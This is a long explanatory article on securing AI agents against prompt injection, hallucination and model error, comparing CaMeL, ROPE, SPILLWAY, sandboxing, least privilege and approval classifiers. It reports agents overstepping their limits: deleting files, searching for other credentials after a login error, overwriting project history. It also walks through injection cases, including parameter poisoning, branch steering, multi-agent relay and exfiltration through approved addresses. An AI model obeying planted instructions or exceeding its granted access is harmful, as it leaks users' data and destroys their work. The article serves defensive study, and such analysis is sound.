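The result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try. They weren't, because Anthropic chose them, and an attacker will look for what Anthropic left out.

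The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both could accept that the success rate of attacks will keep falling without reaching a guaranteed zero. David C recommends measures that lower the rate, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025, according to The Decoder, that the problem may never be fully solved. The remaining dispute is over how much access a low rate justifies. A success rate of one in 10,000 may be acceptable for an agent that sorts a calendar, but perhaps not for one that can empty a company's bank account, especially if an attacker can keep trying. David C thinks that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

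He also sees a warning in the history of SQL injection. People first described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built unprotected databases into a large share of websites. Safer defaults made such attacks rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies are now adding language models to their products in the same way, and would rather they relied mainly on ordinary code that limits what the system can do.

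## CaMeL: separating the plan from untrusted data

In March 2025, Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a system of the kind David C prefers. It is designed on the assumption that an attacker can fool any model that reads untrusted text, and it relies on ordinary code to limit the damage. Its strictest version stopped all of Choi and colleagues' data injections, but it also made the agent fail more than half the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete.

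### Two models instead of one

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023), which suggested splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads anything a stranger could have written. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes values between the models.

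Suppose an employee asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text under the label `$VAR1`. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarize `$VAR1`. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model outputs a command to display `$VAR2`. Throughout, the privileged model receives only the labels, not the text of the email or the summary. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything.

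The controller can safely pass the privileged model an answer it can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. It must not pass on free text, because a summary can contain an injection.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. It also fails if a user pastes an attacker's text into her request.

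### The wrong address in the right plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the paper that introduced CaMeL, identified a further weakness. Willison (2025) said in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this weakness was new to him. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

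The privileged model can plan this without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. An attacker who can write in the notes can make that model return a different address. The assistant then carries out every step as planned and sends the document to the attacker.

This is a case of parameter poisoning. Willison's design protects the control flow (which tools the assistant calls and in what order) but not the data flow (the values in those calls).

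### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a program that checks the data flow. It handles a request in four steps:

1. The privileged model, or planner, reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model and requires an answer in a set format, such as an email address.
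3. The interpreter tags every value with its provenance and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that inspect the call and its arguments, then allow or deny it and give a reason.

CaMeL's designers call the tags "capabilities", but the tags label data, while the capabilities Hardy proposed give access to files. Tracking data this way is a form of information-flow control, a much older technique in computer security.

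For Bob's document, the planner's program might look like this in simplified form:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
title = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the company's policy lets CaMeL email a document to anyone who already has permission to read it, but requires CaMeL to ask the user before sending it to anyone else. If the notes are genuine and Bob has access to the document, CaMeL sends the email.

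If an attacker has planted his own address in the notes and the quarantined model returns it, the program's five lines do not change. At the last line, the interpreter stops and prompts the user because the recipient is not among the document's permitted readers, and it sends the document only if the user approves the address.

The outcome depends as much on the policy as on the program. If Bob requested the document because he had no access to it, the same policy also interrupts the legitimate email. If the attacker changes the document's name instead of the address, Bob may receive a different file that he is allowed to read. Without a policy, CaMeL would send the document to the attacker, as Willison's earlier design would.

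### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define the guarantee most clearly in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which one of CaMeL's designers co-wrote. The main part of the guarantee, which they call control-flow integrity, is that the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. CaMeL also enforces a chosen policy on every call, so the full guarantee is only as strong as that policy.

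Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. If the plan is to pay overdue invoices and file the rest, a false date can trigger a payment.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe an extreme case they found when running CaMeL without policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the program would carry out whatever instructions the file contained. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore choose which tool to run without changing the program.

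The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter tracks every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found places where it doesn't:

- If a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, leaving the variable unchanged can also reveal the secret. CaMeL tags the variable only when the program does change it.
- When the planner's program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the result can count as trusted.
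- An outer program restarts a failed run, and the interpreter doesn't track what this program learns. Each blocked attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so enough attempts can reveal all of it.

An outside attacker doesn't write the program, so he can exploit these faults only if the planner happens to produce code that exposes them. The second seems the most likely to matter, since programs often build messages by inserting values into text. Programmers could fix all three, but there is no mathematical proof that CaMeL is free of others. Its designers called formalising the system a "crucial direction" for further work.

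These doubts are narrower than those about training and classifiers, which offer only probabilistic protection. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. He argues that stopping 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

### Agents that call other agents

Control-flow integrity can fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that read a database, an agent that sent messages, and an orchestrator that assigned work to both. A user asked the system to summarize all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

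The orchestrator's program fetched the data and had its quarantined model summarise it, as planned. The program then inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the attacker. A provenance-based policy would probably not have helped, because the attacker's address reached the messaging agent as part of a trusted request.

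Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags as it moves between agents. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL, averaged across five models. These are AgentDojo's old attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the demonstration is stronger evidence that the weakness exists than the 0.2% is of how large it is.

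### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. According to Garby and colleagues, two injections succeeded in the designers' tests. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, which the attacker had altered. The designers consider this an attack that CaMeL cannot prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring program counted the quotation as a successful attack.

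When Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks themselves, they tried CaMeL with its policies on and off. They gave each of two models 16 tasks three times, and counted only the attack runs that finished:

| CaMeL's policies | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| On | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

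The separate planner stopped nearly every attack by itself. Adding the policies stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. But policies are more useful than AgentDojo makes them look. In 97 of its 144 banking attack cases, the attacker needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain, so a fixed plan is normally enough to stop the attack. A policy is needed to stop attacks that only change an argument, such as the address in Bob's notes.

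Even without any policies, CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared ordinary agents with CaMeL agents on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners seem to lose fewer tasks, though this is based on only two models.

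Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a report and finds a reference to a second one can open that too, but a CaMeL program does so only if the planner included that step in advance. The planner also has to write code that processes a tool's output without having seen any, so the researchers first had to add a description of the output format to each tool.

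AgentDyn, where some tasks depend on legitimate outside instructions, is even harder for CaMeL. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites the same result from AgentDyn's designers and says CaMeL failed because it can't handle work that goes beyond the initial prompt.

The extra model calls cost money too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task as an agent with no defence. A company can reduce this cost by using a smaller quarantined model, since extracting an address is easier than writing a plan. If that model runs on the user's computer, the planner's provider never receives the contents of the user's files.

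Someone also has to write and update the policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden, and the risk that users who see too many approval requests will start approving everything.

### Direct injection, hallucination and model error

CaMeL trusts the user's request and whatever program the planner makes of it, so it offers much less protection when either is the problem.

CaMeL would have treated the player who won Freysa's prize by direct injection as a trusted user, and a manipulated planner could have written a one-line program that called `approveTransfer`. A policy forbidding payments from the pool to players could still have blocked the call. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe calls even when the plan is corrupt.

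If the planner hallucinates a package name, it writes the name straight into the program. The name didn't come from a tool result, so the interpreter doesn't tag it as untrusted, and a policy that checks only provenance will allow the installation. A policy that compares the name with an approved list would block it.

The quarantined model can also hallucinate. The required format ensures that its answer is an email address, but not that the address is Bob's. A policy on recipients might catch a wrong address, but a false figure in a summary for the user would get through, because policies normally allow the system to display summaries.

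In some cases, writing a program could prevent a hallucination. The assistant that deleted the invoice spreadsheet had invented a copy in the archive. Given the same request, a CaMeL planner could write a program that listed both folders and deleted only the files that appeared in both. The interpreter would compare the real lists and not delete the spreadsheet. This works only if the planner writes the comparison as code rather than asking the quarantined model which files have copies.

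But hiding data from a planner can also lead it to make up the missing values, even when there is no attacker. Ma and colleagues describe a test of PFI, a defence that replaces untrusted values with placeholders before the planner reads them. The user asked the agent to send some login keys to Alice Miller, whose address was in the inbox. The planner couldn't see the address, so it made one up and sent the keys there. In another of their tests, the defence DRIFT drew up a list of expected values from the request alone and guessed a colleague's address. It then rejected the real address because it didn't match the guess, and the agent sent the colleague's summary to the guessed address.

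CaMeL doesn't correct a planner that misreads a request either. If the planner turns "clear out the 2025 invoices" into a program that deletes the spreadsheet, the interpreter will run it. A policy requiring approval for deletions would give the employee a chance to object.

A fixed plan can also pass a mistake on to later steps. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw cases where agents could not find data for the requested machine or dates and instead returned data for a nearby machine or period. The calling agent's planner had already written its program, so the program could use the wrong data. An ordinary agent would at least have read the reply before its next step.

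### Letting the agent see the data again

Several newer systems keep CaMeL's idea of checking where values come from but relax its rules to complete tasks that those rules block. Garby and colleagues let their agent's planner mark some untrusted values as acceptable before anything has read them. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the planner can approve using an account number from that file. The agent also tests its program on made-up data first, so it can correct errors without learning anything from the attacker's text.

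With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Provenance checks have trouble with this attack because the real and false instructions come from the same file.

ROPE, which Ma and colleagues released in August 2026, has no fixed plan. The agent reads everything and chooses each step as it goes. Before the agent starts, another model, the router, reads only trusted information, chiefly the user's request, and decides which sources may supply each sensitive argument, such as a recipient or an account number. This resembles AuthorityFlow, but ROPE's final check uses an ordinary program instead of a model. The program labels content using facts that the platform confirms,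 such as a verified sender or the user's own order records. It then allows a sensitive value only if the whole value appears in a permitted source.

If the user says that Bob's address is in an email from Carol, ROPE can accept an address from Carol's verified messages and reject one from a stranger who claims to be Carol. But it would refuse the original request about the meeting notes, because anybody might have edited the file. Ma and colleagues report the same problem with an electricity bill that the user asked the agent to pay. The supplier's account number appeared only on the bill, so ROPE blocked the genuine payment.

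On AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, the results were:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |

Three of ROPE's five designers also helped create AgentDyn, so it would be useful to repeat the results on someone else's benchmark. ROPE also needs a good router. With cheaper routers, the agent completed 20.0% to 23.3% of tasks, and up to 5.8% of attacks succeeded. When the router was forbidden to loosen any default rule, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed at most 18.3% of tasks with the cheaper routers.

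Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded in their standard tests. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which ROPE doesn't check. In 21, it was in text sent to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value come entirely from a source that an attacker could edit.

ROPE can stop some accidents too. An invented recipient will normally fail the check because it appears in no permitted source. By default, ROPE also blocks irreversible actions, such as deleting a code repository, unless the user's request names the target. That rule would suit a case like PocketOS, but only if every way of deleting something is a tool that ROPE covers. This is hard to guarantee with shell commands, which can contain almost any action.

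### SPILLWAY

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) also does without a fixed plan, and it doesn't need a router. It relies on the fact that tools already keep senders, account numbers and similar identities in dedicated fields, while planted instructions usually sit in free text. Before the application turns a tool's result into text for the model, SPILLWAY copies the values in those fields to a list. The agent can then send a message or payment only to a target that the user named or that is on the list, with a few fixed exceptions. A forged record in the body of an email should not get onto the list, because SPILLWAY still treats it as part of the body.

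This check alone would block Bob's document, since his address appears only in free text. SPILLWAY therefore lets a judge model reconsider many of the refused calls. The judge can approve a call only if it finds that the user's request implies this recipient and that the user asked for this action and content. A separate filter first removes passages that look like instructions, and the judge can't approve a target that appeared in one of them. An attacker who replaced Bob's address without adding any instruction might still get past both the filter and the judge.

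In the designers' tests on AgentDojo, none of 2,847 standard attacks on three models sent anything to an attacker's target. Without an attack, the defended agents completed 52.2% of tasks on average, compared with 54.0% for agents with no defence. Lim and colleagues also compared SPILLWAY with ROPE, using the router that ROPE's designers had used. Attacks got through ROPE on three of seven groups of tasks, at rates of 1.0% to 4.8%, and through SPILLWAY on none. Under attack, agents using SPILLWAY completed 61.2% of tasks on AgentDojo and 44.8% on AgentDyn, compared with 53.0% and 38.5% for agents using ROPE.

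Those results probably overstate how well SPILLWAY works. One rule in its filter removes text in the exact wrapper that AgentDojo's standard attack uses, and all three models are small or old. However, on the one model that the researchers tested without the filter, the check on targets still stopped every attack. The researchers also replayed stronger attacks, and 0.6% succeeded in one set and 1.4% in another, but they didn't adapt these attacks to SPILLWAY. They didn't test CaMeL.

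Like ROPE, SPILLWAY can't stop a phishing link in a message to a legitimate recipient. It is also weak with email, because anyone who writes to the user appears in a sender field and so gets onto the list. In a test of this weakness, only one of 126 attacks worked on the undefended agent. SPILLWAY blocked that attack, but one case is too little evidence to show whether it reliably stops attacks of this kind.

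### Who uses these designs

No mainstream agent product is known to have adopted CaMeL in full. In an undated SC Media article written after April 2026, a writer at the security company Sophos found that no widely used agent framework had adopted either CaMeL or Willison's earlier design. The writer listed Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI among those that hadn't, and said no version of CaMeL was ready for production use.

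Google has used part of this idea in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic" that reviews each action the browser's agent proposes. Parker, of Chrome's security team, writes that Willison's design and CaMeL partly inspired the critic, and Google Cloud also credits CaMeL. The critic receives only a description of the action, never the raw web page, so text on a page can't reach it directly.

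But Chrome's planner still reads web pages, and Parker acknowledges that this leaves it vulnerable to indirect injection. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan, whereas Chrome keeps it away from a second model, the critic, which can veto each step. If an injection changes Chrome's plan, the critic has to detect that the new action doesn't serve the user. Google also limits which sites the agent can use for a task and has the agent ask for the user's approval before purchases and other sensitive actions.

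The tasks that agents can no longer complete under CaMeL may explain much of its slow adoption. A coding agent constantly reads error messages and unfamiliar files to decide what to do next, and a program written in advance handles that kind of work worst. CaMeL fits better where the steps rarely change and the company already has rules about them, as when an agent pays invoices from a fixed set of suppliers.

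## Limits on tools, permissions and unapproved actions

CaMeL needs a planner, an interpreter and a set of policies. A developer can often get some of the same protection with less work by removing tools and permissions the agent doesn't need. An assistant with no way to delete files can't delete the wrong one, whether the cause is an attacker's instruction, an invented fact or a misread request.

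### A mail assistant that can also send

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but its developer has connected it to a ready-made mail extension that can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email whose text makes the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it.

One remedy is an email extension that can only read messages. Planted text may still fool the model, but the model has no send function to call. This works just as well when there is no attacker. The model might invent a customer's refund request and try to confirm it, or it might read "get back to the landlord about the lease", which the user wrote as a reminder to himself, as an order. In both cases, the model can't send the email.

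The developer can also remove the permission to send. Under OAuth, a common standard for granting access, the mail service gives the application a token that allows only certain actions. If the token allows only reading, the mail service will refuse to send anything, even if a send function is still connected. OWASP describes how an unneeded function can remain connected when developers try out an extension, switch to a better one and leave the old one available. Limiting the token matters even more if the agent can run commands, because it could then write its own request to the mail service, as the PocketOS agent did to Railway. However, a read-only token won't prevent the agent from sending mail if it can use a more powerful token stored on the same disk.

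Some assistants do have to send mail. For those, OWASP suggests that the user review every draft and press "send" himself. This leaves the function and the permission in place, so the protection depends on what the user notices:

| Cause | Read-only function or token | User reviews every draft |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Nothing goes to the attacker by email, but the summary may contain his link | Works if the user spots a strange recipient or attachment |
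| Hallucination | No email repeats the invented fact, but the summary may | Works if the user knows the fact is false or looks it up |
| Model error | No unintended email goes out, but the summary may omit an important message | Works best here, because the user knows what he meant |

Even the read-only assistant could leak data if an attacker can make the program that displays its summaries load an image whose URL contains the data, as in EchoLeak.

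### Narrow tools and the user's own access

These changes apply least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task needs. OWASP extends it to agents with broader tasks. If an agent has to save its output to a file, OWASP prefers giving it a tool that only writes files, rather than a shell that would also let it run any other command. Such a tool can still write the wrong thing, but it can't install a package or contact a server.

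OWASP also advises developers to connect an agent to other systems under the identity of the person it is working for. It gives the example of a tool that is meant to read one user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everyone's. A user who injects instructions directly could use that tool to read colleagues' files. If the tool used that user's own login, it could open only the files the user already had access to.

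Limiting an agent to its user's own permissions does much less against indirect injection. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot read the files with the employee's own access, which was the access the attacker wanted. The limit also does little to prevent accidents, since people usually have permission to delete their own work. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore distinguishes access from authorisation, since a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

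One way to limit an agent's access is to give it a credential that works only for a particular job. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the real GitHub login stays outside the agent's machine, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The agent has a limited credential that works only with an intermediary program. That program checks, for example, that the agent is changing only its assigned branch of the code, then adds the real login and passes the request on. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, discusses going further by granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it immediately afterward. The Forum concedes that this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

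The system that receives a request should also run its own check on whether to allow it. OWASP uses the term "complete mediation" for checking every request this way. Meta's password resets lacked one such check, a comparison of email addresses. But these checks can only enforce written rules, so they wouldn't stop an assistant with permission to delete files in the shared folder from deleting the invoice spreadsheet.

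### Isolated execution

Coding agents need a shell for much of their work, so developers often restrict the shell's environment rather than remove the shell. In Anthropic's 2025 sandbox for Claude Code, commands can change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic argues that neither limit is enough alone, because an agent with open network access could send out any password file it can read, and an agent that can change system files could undo the network limit.

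Isolation is most valuable when a malicious instruction arrives as part of an ordinary user request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked him to run it. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud login keys and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic calls this direct injection because the text came from the user, although it is indirect by the earlier definition. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request would not flag the theft, because the request included it. A sandbox prevents the theft if it blocks access to either the keys or the server.

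Anthropic has also found gaps in its own isolation. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's service for its models. An outside researcher planted instructions in a file, along with an access key for the researcher's Anthropic account. Claude uploaded the user's files to that account, and the network filter let them through because the address was approved. EchoLeak had exploited an approved Microsoft service in much the same way. Anthropic now checks whose key each request carries, and it advises developers to treat approval of an address as permission to use everything available there.

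Accidents can still happen inside the boundary. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with write access to a project folder can damage the code in it, and that the built-in sandbox covers Claude Code's shell commands but not its file-editing tools. Cowork lets users share a folder with permission to read and write but not delete. That would have kept the invoice spreadsheet from being deleted, but an agent that can write to a file may still be able to overwrite it.

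### Measures that only limit the damage

OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately because they don't prevent a harmful action. Logging records what the agent and the systems around it did, so someone can respond. Rate limits cap how many actions the agent can take in a given time, which gives that person more time to notice a problem.

Rate limits and logs help less when a single action can do serious harm. If the mail assistant can send only five messages an hour, an attacker can't use it to spam thousands of people. But one message can carry the most valuable document in the inbox, and the PocketOS agent did its damage with one request. Injection can also be hard to spot in logs. Anthropic observes that when planted text steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows a successful, authorised request, so a monitor may find nothing unusual.

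Delayed deletion, as at Railway, and separate backups also limit the damage after a wrong call. A backup protects against both deletion and overwriting, provided the agent's credentials don't also give access to the backup. These measures work whatever the cause of the call, and they would greatly reduce the harm from many of the accidents described earlier. They don't help with disclosure, because nobody can make a stolen document secret again. A developer could delay outgoing emails and payments for the same reason as deletions, but users will accept a two-day wait for a deletion much more readily than for a reply to a customer.

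### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Least privilege means removing the abilities a task doesn't need. It is little help when a task needs several risky abilities at once, a problem that two well-known design rules address.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises people never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the content that make the agent collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this. Willison thinks external communication is usually the easiest to remove, since an assistant without private data or outside content isn't much use. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outbound network requests. Planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers,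 but the attacker has fewer ways to get data out.

The trifecta is a rule about theft. An email that tricks an agent into deleting files needs no way to send data out, so the rule doesn't cover it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
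- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as a file or a bank balance. If a task requires all three properties, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like OWASP's. The developer can remove [A] by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders. Running it without any real private data removes [B], but is useful mainly for testing. Requiring a person to approve drafts to anyone but trusted recipients removes [C]. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it might search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

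Willison, in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of changing state because it covers attacks that the trifecta leaves out. But he soon objected, in a forum post as simonw (2025), that Meta's diagram marked the combination of [A] and [C] as safe, when an agent without sensitive access can still do harm. For example, the remote-work bot of 2022 had no private data, but strangers got it to post threats.

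### A deletion with no attacker

Neither rule would have stopped the assistant that invented an archived copy of the invoice spreadsheet. An employee gave it the task, and it read only a list of the company's own files, so it processed no untrusted content. It had access to company data and could delete files, which makes it a [BC] agent, a type that Meta's rule allows to work without supervision.

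One of Meta's examples is similar to the PocketOS deletion. In it, an internal coding agent can access and change some production systems, and its developers want to minimise human intervention. To satisfy the rule, they filter out data from untrusted authors. This is a sensible precaution against injection, but it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the wrong volume.

Meta acknowledges this, listing agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't adequately cover and calling the rule a supplement to least privilege. The rule does what Meta intended, but a developer who uses it as a complete checklist will approve agents that can destroy a company's data by accident. Under the rule, an agent's protection against accidents also depends on whether it happens to be exposed to attackers. If the same coding agent also browsed the open web, it would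 have all three properties and need supervision, and a supervisor might then catch an accidental deletion.

Package hallucination is another problem for the rule. A [BC] coding agent may start with only trusted data, then invent a package name and install code that a stranger has published under that name. The filter on incoming data has to cover package downloads too, or the agent acquires [A] through its own mistake.

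To guard against accidents, a developer needs to ask what the worst single tool call would do and whether anyone could undo it. Asking this leads developers to narrow permissions, add delays and keep backups even when every input is trustworthy.

### How carefully people approve requests

OWASP and Meta rely on human approval for actions too dangerous to leave to the agent. Anthropic has published the most data on how people respond to approval requests, and the results are discouraging. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

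A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably safe. If 97% were safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. A research company tested attentiveness more directly by hiring 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

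The testers had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. The decline fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people who answer the same question all day stop reading it.

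Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, though they also interrupted the agent more often. The Frontier Model Forum worries that approvals which users click through create an "illusion of oversight".

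In Anthropic's internal use, isolating Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent only had to ask about actions that crossed the sandbox's boundary. Attention fell over a session in the experiment, so fewer prompts should lead to better decisions, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of that.

The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as its frequency. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than safety, but users can judge a plan against their own intentions, which they often can't do with a long shell command. Careful reading can't help when the prompt contains a false fact, such as a forged maintainer's name.

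### What automatic approval misses

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier that checks risky tool calls before they run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the model's explanations or the tool results. The model's explanations therefore can't influence whether the classifier approves an action, and text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier.

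Auto mode blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. This suggests there's little point in asking a tired user to confirm commands the classifier has passed.

Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch accidents, drawing on its own log of past cases. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent apparently did. Anthropic says auto mode would block both actions.

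In March, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the actions in which Claude had accidentally exceeded its instructions. The test set contained only 52 such actions, all real, so that is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier's fast first stage missed only 6.6% of these actions but wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic therefore added a slower second stage, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

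If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent found in a search from one it hallucinated, because the classifier doesn't receive the search results. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding the results helps the classifier resist prompt injection. The classifier can still block the call because the user never named the job.

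Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, and the attackers had optimised their attacks against an older model. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, wants more independent confirmation. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also doubts that any such check could stop a package whose test instructions tell developers to fetch some files with a second, malicious package, because the command looks like normal work. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach anything harmful.

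Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, though it has also shown how badly people review. The advice is compatible with that finding if such reviews are rare and the reviewer takes time over them. The testers did not work under those conditions, and most developers don't when they respond to permission prompts.

### Whether tight limits make agents useless

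Each limit also restricts useful work. A coding agent that may not run commands, for example, can't test its own code. The Frontier Model Forum warns that restricting an agent's scope can make it less usable, and OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said that Lockdown Mode was "not meant for everyone" because of its effect on functionality. Companies are under strong pressure to grant more access. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, because this makes developers more productive, and that it would have rejected the idea out of hand a year earlier.

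Some limits allow an agent more freedom elsewhere. An agent in a sandbox with no valuable credentials can run for hours without asking for approval, because the worst it can do is spoil its own workspace. Anthropic offers a ready-made container for Claude Code for this purpose. It also points out that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database much more widely than one that can write to production. A contained agent may well be both safer and more useful than one that has full access but stops for approval every few minutes.

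That reply works when the agent's output can wait for review, as with code that a developer merges later. It is weaker when the task is to change something valuable. An agent can't migrate a live database from a sandbox that excludes the database, so the company has to accept some risk. It can reduce that risk with a credential for that database alone, a tested backup that the agent can't touch, and a person who checks the migration plan.

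### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

Companies that use several agent products have to set these limits separately in each one. The Agent Control Standard is meant to let them write a policy once. Bargury's company Zenity and others made it public in May 2026, and in September the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

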